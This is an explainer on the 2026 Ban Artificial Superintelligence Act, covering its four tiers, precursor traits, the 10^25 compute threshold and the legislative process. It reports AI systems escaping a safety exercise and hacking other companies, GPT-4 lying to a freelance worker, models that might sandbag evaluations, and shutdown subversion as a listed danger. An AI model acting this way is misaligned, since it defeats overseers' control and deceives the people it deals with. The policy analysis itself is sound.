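# The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026

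## What is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, and where did it come from?

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is a bill before the United States Congress that would permanently outlaw artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people or that could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also halt development of the most powerful AI systems below that level until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence is working and has set safety rules. After that, a company would need federal permission, called a charter, to build or sell such systems (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). People who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which would end their existence or their right to operate. The bill would also commit the United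 States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced it on 23 September 2026. The Senate text is S. 5493 of the 119th Congress.

### Four tiers of AI

In effect, the bill sorts AI systems into four tiers, with different rules for each. The top tier is artificial superintelligence, which nobody could ever build or deploy, even with a charter. According to Stan, a system meets the definition if it either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A system with middling general ability would therefore count if it could plan and carry out such a catastrophe.

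The ban also covers a second tier: systems with any of six "precursor characteristics", which the bill lists on the theory that each could lead to superintelligence. They include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The first on the list is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system in this tier, even for use inside the company that made it. Reason, a libertarian magazine hostile to the bill, notes that the sponsors' own press release describes today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI". If that description is right,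 the second tier would include some existing systems.

The third tier covers advanced AI systems, defined by the amount of computation used to make them. The threshold is 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. Work on these systems would stop immediately. When the pause ended, developers would have to submit plans to the Department before starting on a new system and get its final approval before releasing one to the public.

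The bill leaves all other AI systems alone. Casar told reporters that it would not pause all AI, and he spoke warmly of the medical breakthroughs AI might bring. But a system belongs to this fourth, unrestricted tier only if it is small enough and lacks dangerous capabilities. Reason's description of the text mentions no minimum size for the precursor rule, so a small model that turned out to be good at designing pathogens would apparently be banned however little computation its makers had used. A chartered company could likewise start work on a lawful system and end up with a prohibited one. The sponsors seem to have foreseen this, since the Department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Bernie Sanders's Senate office.

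### The technical terms

A developer can find itself in that position because of how it makes AI models. A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, is a mathematical function containing billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. At first the numbers are random and the output is gibberish. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts each parameter slightly to make the actual next token more probable. This process repeats over trillions of tokens. In later stages, developers reward the model for answers that people prefer, or for solving problems that a computer can check, such as writing a program that runs correctly.

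Developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it after it is built, because they don't program its abilities by hand. This complicates a law that prohibits systems based on what they can do.

Computation is easier to predict. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and a common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^25, operations, which is almost exactly the bill's threshold. Since the developer chooses both numbers, it can tell in advance roughly how a planned model will compare with that threshold.

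The industry calls its most capable models "frontier" models. The term is relative, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary now, whereas a threshold of 10^25 operations stays fixed until someone changes the law or the rules.

An AI agent is a model connected to software that treats some of its output as commands to open a web page, edit a file or run a program, whereas a chatbot produces text for a person to read. The software carries out each command and returns the result to the model, which produces the next command, until the task is finished or something stops the process. Agents can work for long stretches without anyone watching each step, and many can work at once. In their announcement, the sponsors relied heavily on an incident that became public in July 2026, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a safety exercise and broke into the systems of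 Hugging Face, another AI company.

Two further terms, both used loosely, describe levels of AI ability. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, ordinarily means AI that could equal human reasoning across the board, and superintelligence means AI that goes beyond that. Roll Call describes both as theoretical, though AGI may soon exist or may exist already. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Walker, 2026), published by Axios, reports that OpenAI released a model called Astra on the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. In the week the bill was introduced, President Donald Trump said he would call AI in general "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. A statute needs a more settled meaning, and the bill supplies its own definition of superintelligence.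 That definition is broader than the ordinary one because it includes any system capable of disempowering humanity, whatever its other abilities.

Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Companies such as OpenAI instead keep the parameters of their leading models on their own servers and sell access, so they can change or withdraw a model. The maker of an open-weight model can't change or withdraw the copies other people have downloaded. This matters because the bill forbids possession as well as development, and an open-weight model may be in the possession of thousands of people with no connection to the company that trained it.

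### The sponsors

Sanders, 85, is an independent senator who caucuses with the Democrats and has run for president twice. Casar is a House Democrat and chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, the party's left-wing group in the chamber.

Both men became interested in AI largely because of its economic effects. On 25 February 2026 Sanders told the Senate that the world was at the beginning of "the most profound technological revolution in world history" (Congressional Record, 2026). A month later he introduced a bill with the long title *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), which went to the Senate's commerce committee. In June he proposed a sovereign wealth fund, a publicly owned investment fund, financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. In an interview earlier in the year, Casar said that Democrats were "in the wilderness"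 on AI and ought to become "AI populists", on the side of working people who suspect that the technology will make a few billionaires into trillionaires and millions of Americans poorer. In a Politico report, *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*, Dahlkamp and Brugger (2026) describe the pair as leading voices on the left about mass job loss.

By September they were also worried that the companies were losing control of what they build. The press release of 3 September combines both worries in its promise to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". It cites the fact that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged within a few weeks that their models had hacked into other companies' systems. Sanders concluded that firms which admit they are losing control should not be the ones to decide whether to continue.

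This was not the obvious position for a progressive to take. Walker places Sanders with the "doomers", who fear that very advanced AI could cause a literal apocalypse. Walker also notes the opposing view that such talk hypes the industry and distracts from the harm AI does to people now. Sanders and Casar take up both concerns, saying that the concentration of wealth and the loss of control both stem from a handful of companies making decisions that belong to the public.

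*‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Fortune, treats the bill as a guide to how the Democratic Party's progressive wing plans to handle AI in the November midterms and the 2028 presidential race. Other Democrats were acting on AI in the same weeks. On 22 September, Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California had just signed an order to speed up his state's system of independent oversight. On the right, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon shares Sanders's opposition to data centers, and the two attended the same AI conference in mid-September.

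### From announcement to introduction

Sanders and Casar announced the bill on Thursday 3 September 2026 but did not introduce it that day. The press release calls it "forthcoming legislation", and Dahlkamp and Brugger wrote that the two men were "preparing to introduce a bill". Walker noted on the afternoon of the announcement that Sanders and Casar had not yet released the full text.

Several outlets mistook the bill's announcement on 3 September for its introduction. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that Sanders introduced the legislation that day, and MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, gave the same date. The distinction matters because the announcement and the bill define superintelligence differently. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from Sanders and Casar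 dated 3 September, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks. The introduced text, as Stan describes it, requires a system to beat human performance in most of them. An AI that matched people in many fields without surpassing them would fit the summary's definition but might fall outside the bill's.

On 15 September, Sanders spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference in Washington on AI legislation. The next day, he and a group of AI experts briefed senators at the Capitol.

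The sponsors introduced the bill on Wednesday 23 September. They gave it first to the Associated Press, which published its report that morning, and Sanders later took questions from reporters by telephone. His office released the full text with a section-by-section summary. The Chinese president, Xi Jinping, was in Washington that week on a state visit, and Roll Call reported that Sanders called on Trump to seek joint restrictions with Xi, including a prohibition of superintelligence. The bill had no number when Roll Call published its story that afternoon. It is now S. 5493, according to the official text that Reason links to.

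### What happens to a bill after introduction

Any member of Congress can introduce a bill, and doing so is the easiest step in American lawmaking. Senate bill numbers begin with "S." and House bill numbers begin with "H.R." Members introduce bills in their own chamber, so partners from the two chambers file matching versions. Each version then goes to one or more committees responsible for its subject. A committee can hold hearings, amend the text and vote to send the bill to the full chamber. It can also do nothing, and most bills never get past committee.

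A bill that does emerge needs a majority in the House. In the Senate, it usually needs 60 of the 100 votes to end debate, after which a simple majority can pass it. Both chambers must pass identical text before the bill goes to the president, who can sign or veto it. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

All of this has to happen within a single two-year Congress. The 119th ends on 3 January 2027, a little over three months after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses. The sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the next Congress, where it would get a new number and start again in committee.

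## Which AI systems would the bill ban outright?

The bill would ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as any system that outperforms people at most kinds of thinking or is able to destroy or disempower humanity. No model on sale in December 2026 clearly fits either description. The bill would also ban any system with even one of six precursor characteristics, several of which describe things that leading models already do. The list of characteristics therefore matters more to today's companies than the definition of superintelligence.

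### The performance test

Under the introduced text, as Stan reports it, a system is superintelligent if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The word "cognitive" excludes physical skills such as mending a pipe. "Human performance" is vaguer and could mean the performance of an average adult, a competent professional or the best person in the world. A model that drafts contracts better than most adults but worse than most lawyers would beat the first standard at that task but not the second.

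"Most" presumably means more than half, but a regulator would first need a list of domains and tasks to count, and the result would depend on how that list divided up human thought. Suppose the list has ten domains containing 1,000 tasks, and a system beats people at all 600 tasks in four of the domains but at none in the other six. The system beats people at 60 percent of the tasks but in only 40 percent of the domains. It would probably qualify, because the definition joins "domains" and "tasks" with "or". A regulator who divided the same four domains into fewer tasks could conclude that the system doesn't qualify.

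The bill's definition requires superiority in "most" domains or tasks, which excludes tools that excel at only one thing. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) shortens the definition to a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". Taken alone, that phrase could describe a chess program.

The sponsors first proposed a broader ban. The 3 September summary from Sanders and Casar used the words "match or exceed", which would have outlawed artificial general intelligence as well as superintelligence. Walker reported the release of OpenAI's Astra the same day. If Astra qualifies as AGI, that definition would have covered a product that was already released.

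Dropping "match" from the definition excludes, on paper, models that only equal human performance, but this may make little difference in practice. A model that reasons only as well as a person can do it many times faster, and its owner can run thousands of copies at once. If speed and volume count as performance, such a model already exceeds people.

The change from "a broad range" to "most" has a clearer effect. A model that beat people in twenty fields, from tax law to radiology, would have covered a broad range even if people were still better in a hundred others. Under the introduced wording, this test would not ban that model.

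The summary also covered any system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" such abilities. Neither Stan nor Cappelletti includes that phrase in describing the introduced definition. If the bill omits it, a developer could train a model to do badly in enough subjects to stay below "most", then restore the missing abilities later. Developers already routinely train models to refuse certain requests, and a modest amount of further training can often undo this. The summary's wording would ban the model even before its abilities were restored.

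The performance test in the Sanders and Casar definition, as reported, also does not require a system to act on its own, so a machine that only answered questions could qualify if its answers were good enough. By contrast, a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defined superintelligence partly by the ability to operate autonomously for long periods, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

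### The catastrophe test

A system would also count as superintelligent if it could plan and execute the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Many chatbots could write some sort of plan for seizing power, but the definition also requires the ability to carry it out. A model running as thousands of agents, with internet access and money to spend, can do far more than the same model sealed inside one computer. The definition covers a "system", which suggests that regulators should consider a model together with the software and permissions around it. A company might then move a model in or out of the definition by changing what it lets the model do.

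The September summary referred to disempowerment, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government", but did not mention destruction. Undermining one government is far less than disempowering humanity, and an AI system might do it by running an effective disinformation campaign. Press accounts of the definition in the introduced bill include destruction but omit the government example. If the bill's text also omits that example, the test is now much harder to meet.

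No leading model has publicly shown anything close to this ability. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July showed that they could get past security controls, but taking power from humanity would require much more than that. Sanders also described the danger as still to come when he spoke to Cappelletti, asking whether people want a superintelligence that could escape human control once it "becomes smarter than human beings".

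No safe experiment can establish whether an AI system could overthrow humanity. Evaluators would have to test it for component abilities, such as hacking, persuasion and copying itself to other computers, and then judge whether together they would be enough.

### Measuring human performance

Researchers regularly compare models with people, so the performance test looks easier to apply, but its result depends on which tasks they choose and how they score the answers.

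A model could exceed human performance at one task and fall short of it at another. For example, it might plan machine learning experiments more efficiently than the best experts in the field, which is a demanding standard, yet sometimes misread a simple diagram that an ordinary adult would read correctly.

Scoring also matters because small error rates compound when a task requires consistency. A model with an independent 97 percent chance of success on each attempt would complete five attempts without a mistake only about 86 percent of the time (0.97^5). The lower figure is more relevant to an office worker who has to do the same thing correctly every day.

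Whether such a model exceeds human performance in "most" tasks depends on the mix of tasks on the list and on whether the model is judged on its best or its typical attempt. A prosecutor might have a reasonable case if the list were mainly written work, such as programming and mathematics, but the case would probably fail if perception and reliability were given full weight.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, has long raised another objection to benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. A model may score well because its training data contained the test questions or very similar ones, and then fail when someone changes the problem. On this view, a high score is poor evidence of general ability, and a law that relied on such scores could ban a model that had only learned to answer the test's questions. A regulator could reduce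 the problem by writing new questions and keeping them secret, but would need to replace them regularly.

The bill would also reverse developers' usual incentives. They now want high benchmark scores because those help sell models, but they would want low ones if a high enough score could make a product illegal. A developer could train a model to underperform on tests deliberately, which evaluators call "sandbagging." Marcus complains that benchmarks overstate what models can do, but regulators enforcing this ban might have more trouble with scores that understate it.

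Lawmakers who want to prevent an outcome usually regulate something easier to observe. Governments limit the spread of nuclear weapons largely by controlling enriched uranium and plutonium, which inspectors can weigh. A poorly chosen substitute can defeat the law's purpose. The federal assault weapons ban of 1994 identified many rifles by features such as bayonet mounts, and manufacturers responded by selling very similar rifles without them.

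The bill bases its permanent ban on the precursor characteristics, and uses training compute to decide which systems to pause and license. Developers can calculate training compute in advance, and regulators can check it against the number of chips used. However, it is an imperfect guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computation. The precursor characteristics are more closely tied to the danger but much harder to measure.

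### The precursor characteristics

The accounts of the text by Roll Call and Reason cover five of the six. They are the capacity to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify the system's own functions
- circumvent restrictions to hack into computers

The remaining one may concern resistance to being switched off. This is a guess based on an earlier document, the September summary, which gives "subverting shutdown commands" and unauthorized cyberattacks as examples of dangerous capabilities.

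According to Reason, the bill defines a precursor characteristic as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, and then lists six. The phrase "could lead to" may simply explain why Congress chose these traits, in which case a prosecutor would only have to prove that a system had one. Or it may add a condition, so that the prosecutor would also have to show that the trait could lead to superintelligence in the system at issue. For example, a small program that bluffs at poker can deceive humans, but nobody thinks its bluffing will lead to superintelligence. The program could be banned under the first reading but would be legal under the second.

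*Reason* favors the stricter interpretation, describing a ban on any system that displays even one of the traits. A defendant would argue for the narrower one, and courts tend to resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. But even if "could" is read as a condition, it sets a low bar, because almost any advance in AI could lead to superintelligence by some route. If a court treated the six traits as examples, it might add others, such as unusual skill at mathematics.

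### Recursive self-improvement

The trait concerning AI research matters most because it is how the bill tries to stop superintelligence before anyone builds it. It is based on the idea of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one still. *What is the artificial intelligence singularity*, by the Washington think tank Third Way, traces the idea to a 1965 paper by the British mathematician I. J. Good. If a machine equals its human designers, it can improve itself at least as well as they can. The improved machine is then better at making the next improvement, which leads to what Good called an "intelligence explosion".

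If the first new generation of AI took 12 months to develop and each generation then doubled the speed of research, the next would take six months, the one after that three, and so on. Since 12 + 6 + 3 + … approaches 24, an unlimited number of generations would fit into two years. In practice, something would prevent this, because training runs take time, chips are scarce, and some experiments can't be rushed.

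Improvements may also become harder to find. If each generation multiplies the speed of research by *r* and the amount of research needed for the next advance by *h*, the time between generations changes by a factor of *h*/*r*. Progress speeds up when *r* is larger than *h*, stays steady when they are equal, and slows down when *h* is larger. People who expect an explosion and people who doubt it disagree largely about which number is larger, and for how long.

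Predictions of when this might happen are a weak basis for a law, and measurements of how much AI already contributes to AI research are more useful. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* advises some skepticism about forecasts from inside AI companies, which benefit from hype. It adds that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, also expect superintelligence in as little as five years.

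The best known of these measurements comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In an assessment of Anthropic published on 5 November 2026 and summarized by Reason, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. If AI accounted for just over half of the acceleration, the pace without it would have been about 1.5 times the earlier one, and AI would have made progress about a third faster than it would otherwise have been. The effect would be greater if AI accounted for more of the acceleration.

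This is evidence that the loop has started, but it does not establish that *r* exceeds *h*, because a one-time increase in speed would produce the same measurement as the first stage of an explosion. The finding also concerns well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to score and perhaps the easiest to improve.

Reason complains that "recursive self-improvement" appears only once in the bill, without a definition. That seems a minor fault, since the ban on research-accelerating AI already covers it. The ban's main weakness is that it also covers much more. A model could "greatly accelerate" AI research by making human researchers far more productive, without helping to design its own successor. Casar, who has since proposed a narrower bill aimed only at recursive self-improvement, pointed to the existing bill when a podcast interviewer asked how such a ban would work.

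### Do today's models have these traits?

Reason argues that the bill would outlaw the models that leading companies are developing now. Much of its evidence comes from the sponsors' announcement, which described current models as able to automate AI research and hack into computers. The bill lists both abilities, and either one would be enough for a system to be banned.

The research trait is harder to judge than Reason suggests. Reason concedes that people could argue over whether doubling the pace of research counts as "greatly" accelerating it, but it treats the word "automate" as decisive. Courts usually try to give every word in a statute some effect. If automating any part of AI research were enough, the bill would ban a tool that automated a trivial part, and the word "greatly" would have little effect. It therefore makes more sense to read "automate" as taking over all or most of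 the research process.

Even then, the line would be hard to find. Suppose people set a research question, then one AI system chose the experiments and interpreted the results while another ran them. Machines would have done nearly all the work on that question. But running an AI company's research program also involves deciding which questions to ask and how to divide up scarce chips, so the company could argue that people still ran the process as a whole. Even if that argument succeeded, the other half of the trait covers systems that "greatly accelerate" research, and METR's estimate makes it hard for Anthropic, at least, to be confident that its models do not.

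There is much less room for argument about hacking. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all acknowledged that their models got into other companies' systems. A company could say it has since added safeguards, but these may not remove the model's capacity to hack.

Deception is the broadest trait, because any model that can play a character or write a convincing villain can probably mislead someone. In 2023, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 described a test in which the model got a freelance worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. Newer models are far more capable. Congress may have had something narrower in mind, such as lying to the people overseeing the system, but the phrase that Roll Call reports has no such limit.

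"Uplift" is a term from weapons policy for the help a tool gives someone beyond what they could get elsewhere. Researchers can measure it by comparing the work of people given an AI model with the work of people given only ordinary internet access. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Without a minimum amount of uplift, a model that explained a chemistry textbook unusually well might count.

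This trait also complicates Casar's enthusiasm for medical breakthroughs. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, Urbina and colleagues (2022) changed their company's drug-discovery model to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. Designing a drug and designing a poison require much of the same knowledge, so a ban based on capacity can't easily permit one while forbidding the other.

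Whether a system can modify its own functions depends on what counts as a function. Few companies let a model change its own parameters freely, but agents commonly edit the notes they use as memory, and some can rewrite parts of the software that runs them. A strict interpretation would cover only models that freely change their own parameters, while a loose one would cover ordinary office software with an agent inside it.

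Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI does little to answer Reason's criticism, because the bill could ban every leading general-purpose model and still leave spam filters and translation programs legal. What Reason presents as a drafting error may be partly intentional. Casar drew attention to the precursor ban on the call with reporters where he gave that assurance. In the September press release from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, he said that AI companies had already produced models "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled" and asked Congress to ban systems of that kind immediately.

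### How a lawful model could become an illegal one

Suppose a hypothetical company holds a charter and trains a general-purpose model with the Department's approval. After training, the company's safety team runs the model as an agent on a closed network and asks it to fetch a file it lacks permission to open. The model finds a flaw in the server's software, uses it to get in, and returns the file.

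The model has now displayed the hacking trait, so all four acts the bill prohibits become relevant. The company possesses a prohibited system by keeping the parameters on its servers. If its engineers keep using the model to write code, they are deploying it, because the ban covers internal use as well as sales. An investor who knows about the test and pays the next installment may be funding a prohibited system. Further training would ordinarily count as development, even if it were meant to make the model safer.

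There must be some lawful way for a company to fix a system that has a precursor characteristic. The September summary suggests one, since it provides for destroying only superintelligence itself and for removing other dangerous capabilities. Stan also notes that the section-by-section summary of the introduced bill lists self-modification as a warning sign. Both passages fit a scheme in which the company repairs the system, but they are hard to reconcile with a flat ban on possessing it unless the law protects the company during the repair.

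The company may not be able to repair its model anyway. It could train the model to refuse requests to break into computers, but the knowledge would remain, and an attacker might find a way to get at it. Removing the knowledge would make the model less useful, because programmers need to recognize security flaws to fix them. Whether a refusal counts as removal depends on whether the ban covers displaying a trait or having the capacity for it, and Reason's account of the bill mentions both.

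Such a law could also discourage testing, since a company that never tested its model would not know what it could do. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations, which reduces the benefit of not testing, but someone who never saw a warning could still more easily deny ignoring one.

### What would be left to license

The charter system would apply to models trained with 10^25 or more operations. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 to train GPT-4, which was released in 2023, so GPT-4 would be just above the threshold. But GPT-4 also lied to the freelance worker. If the deception trait means what it appears to mean, the bill would permanently ban GPT-4 instead of allowing it a charter.

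On that interpretation, hardly any general-purpose language model could get a license. Companies could still apply for charters for large specialized systems, such as models that forecast the weather or generate video. They might also apply for language models if they found a way to remove every listed trait and the models were still worth selling. That would leave little work for a cabinet department with the power to review development plans and approve public releases.

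This mismatch is the best argument for interpreting the traits narrowly, because courts are reluctant to read a statute in a way that leaves a large part of it without effect. A judge could reasonably conclude that Congress would not have created a licensing system for advanced AI while banning nearly all the AI that needed a license, and could limit "deceive humans" to serious deception of a system's overseers. But the hacking and research traits would still cover the strongest models, or come close to it. Under this narrower reading, the bill would license general-purpose models somewhat weaker than the best ones of late 2026 and ban those at the frontier.

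The sponsors could remove much of the uncertainty by giving each trait a baseline. The weapons trait, for example, could cover only models that help a trained chemist substantially more than a search engine does, as measured in a controlled trial. The hacking baseline could distinguish finding a flaw in the user's own program from breaking into someone else's network without permission. For AI research, the bill could set a numerical limit on how much a model may speed up the work and name the body that would measure it.

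## What would the pause on advanced AI stop, and when would it end?

The pause would stop companies from developing AI systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. It would start as soon as the bill became law and last until the new Department had its staff and rules. Judging by earlier federal agencies, that would take about three years. By then, developers could probably match most of today's best models using less computation than the threshold.

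### What counts as development

The pause appears to cover fewer acts than the ban. Under the ban, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a prohibited system. Roll Call and Cappelletti describe the pause as a halt to "development", and Stan describes it as a halt to "work". None of the three mentions possession, funding or deployment for the pause. If the bill's text also leaves them out, a court would probably treat the omission as deliberate, as judges usually do when Congress uses a word in one part of a statute but not in another.

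On that reading, a company could keep a model it had finished before the law took effect and continue to use it internally and sell access to it. This would be true only for models without a precursor characteristic, since the ban would apply to the others from the start.

A product that was legal to sell throughout the pause could become illegal to sell on the day the pause ended and the charter requirement began, unless the Department had already granted a charter or the law allowed time to apply for one.

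Models that a company has trained but not released are a harder case. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic has at least three. They date from August, September and November 2026, and the November model is well ahead of anything the company sells. If development ends when training ends, Anthropic could release all three during the pause, before there was a Department to review them. If development includes testing and adjustment before release, it could not release them. Either way, it might still be able to use them internally, including for research on training the next ones.

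Whether the pause covers fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model for a particular purpose, may depend on which training counts toward the threshold. Suppose a university group downloads Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta that is above the threshold, and trains it on 10 million tokens of medical text. That takes about 2.4 × 10^19 operations, less than a millionth of what Meta used. The group is far below the threshold if only the new training counts, but it has developed an advanced AI system during the pause if Meta's original training counts too.

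The European Commission dealt with this problem in its 2025 guidelines on the EU's AI Act. A company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. Stan, Roll Call and Cappelletti don't report a similar provision in the Sanders and Casar bill.

The same uncertainty affects companies that retrain their models, often to fix security flaws or stop harmful behavior. A strict pause on further training would prevent these repairs, but a general exception for updates would let a company add new abilities and call the result an update. In a statement his office released on 3 September, Sen. Bernie Sanders said he wanted to "immediately pause the development of increasingly powerful AI". That suggests a workable rule that would allow retraining unless it made a model more capable,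 but someone would have to test the model before and after retraining.

An immediate start would also apply to training runs in progress. A company that had used 4 × 10^24 of a planned 5 × 10^25 operations would not yet have a system above the 10^25 threshold. It might argue that it could continue to just below the threshold and keep the result. Prosecutors would answer that the company had been developing an advanced system since the first day of the run, because it had planned to exceed the threshold.

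### Which models are above the threshold

The standard estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The computer uses about two of these, a multiplication and an addition, to predict the next token, and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Many recent models use a design called mixture of experts, which sends each token through only part of the network. The parameters that do the work for a given token are called active parameters, and only they belong in the formula, because the rest perform no arithmetic. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens:

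6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24

Kimi K2 is therefore below a third of the threshold. Mistakenly counting all one trillion of its parameters would give 9.3 × 10^25, far above the threshold.

Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Meta published the same total, which is almost four times the threshold, so the pause would have stopped Meta from making its model. It would have allowed Moonshot to make Kimi K2, which came a year later, used about a thirteenth as much computation, and is the better model, particularly at programming.

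The formula covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also use a lot of computation on reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards good answers. Stan's description of advanced systems as those "trained on" 10^25 or more operations would naturally include both stages, so a model that finished pretraining just under the threshold could cross it during reinforcement learning.

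Crossing the threshold of 10^25 operations is no longer very expensive. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and developers typically get about 40 percent of that. At that rate, ten thousand H100s would reach 10^25 operations in 29 days. That is about 7 million chip-hours, or $14 million at $2 per chip-hour. Salaries and failed experiments would add a lot to that, but a well-funded startup could afford it.

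By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Their developers included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral. About two new ones a month had appeared in 2024, and at that rate there would be around 65 by December 2026. The count is uncertain because most of these companies don't publish their training compute, so Epoch infers it from clues such as the size of their data centers.

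### How other laws use such thresholds

The EU's AI Act has the same threshold of 10^25, but crossing it has much milder consequences. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above that level poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The developer can also try to persuade the Commission that its model doesn't pose such a risk, and can keep developing the model in the meantime.

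California's law on frontier AI, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, mainly requires disclosure. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it expressly counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward that total. These developers must report serious safety incidents, and the largest must also publish their safety plans.

Sanders and Casar's bill borrows the threshold of 10^25 operations that Europe uses to decide which models need closer scrutiny. A low threshold does little harm in Europe, because the developer of a harmless model that exceeds it loses some time and money on paperwork. Under the bill, an American developer couldn't make the same model at all until the pause ended.

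There is a reasonable argument for doing so, since Anthropic's recent figures show that a threshold of 10^26 would miss many of the most capable models of 2026.

### How quickly the threshold would become outdated

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published unusually detailed information about the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 operations, including some that were the most capable available when they came out. Public estimates of their training compute had generally been too high, which gives some reason to think that Epoch's count of models above 10^25 operations is too high as well.

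According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the company's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, made the same point on X and clarified that the figures included reinforcement learning. The post also quotes Anthropic's statement that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26. Another LessWrong user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and that Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, may well have used more.

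Most of the 2026 Claude models would therefore fall below California's threshold. Many of them are presumably still above the bill's, but by a factor of less than ten. That margin would shrink as developers found ways to get the same ability from less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would fall below the bill's threshold of 10^25 in about 15 months, and one that takes 3 × 10^25 would do so in a little over seven months.

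The sixfold figure is an estimate. Some techniques save a lot of compute in large training runs but little in small ones, and the past rate of improvement may not continue. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, the compute needed to train a model that takes 10^26 operations today would fall below the threshold after 25 months.

Progress could also be faster than sixfold a year if AI keeps speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers evidence of a speedup, but it warrants some caution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to interpret what they saw. If a sixfold gain took six months instead of a year, the compute needed to train a given model would fall from 10^26 to 10^25 operations in under eight months.

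The pause would encourage research into efficiency. Companies with many idle chips and well-paid researchers would have strong reason to pursue it through experiments below the threshold. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in AI ability to better algorithms, but also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A pause that stopped large training runs would free more compute for experiments.

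In a post, backslashN worries that AI policies that depend on monitoring computation may soon miss dangerous systems, or may already be missing them. The bill's precursor ban partly addresses this, because it apparently applies to models of any size. As efficiency improved, the bill would rely less on the threshold and more on the vague list of traits.

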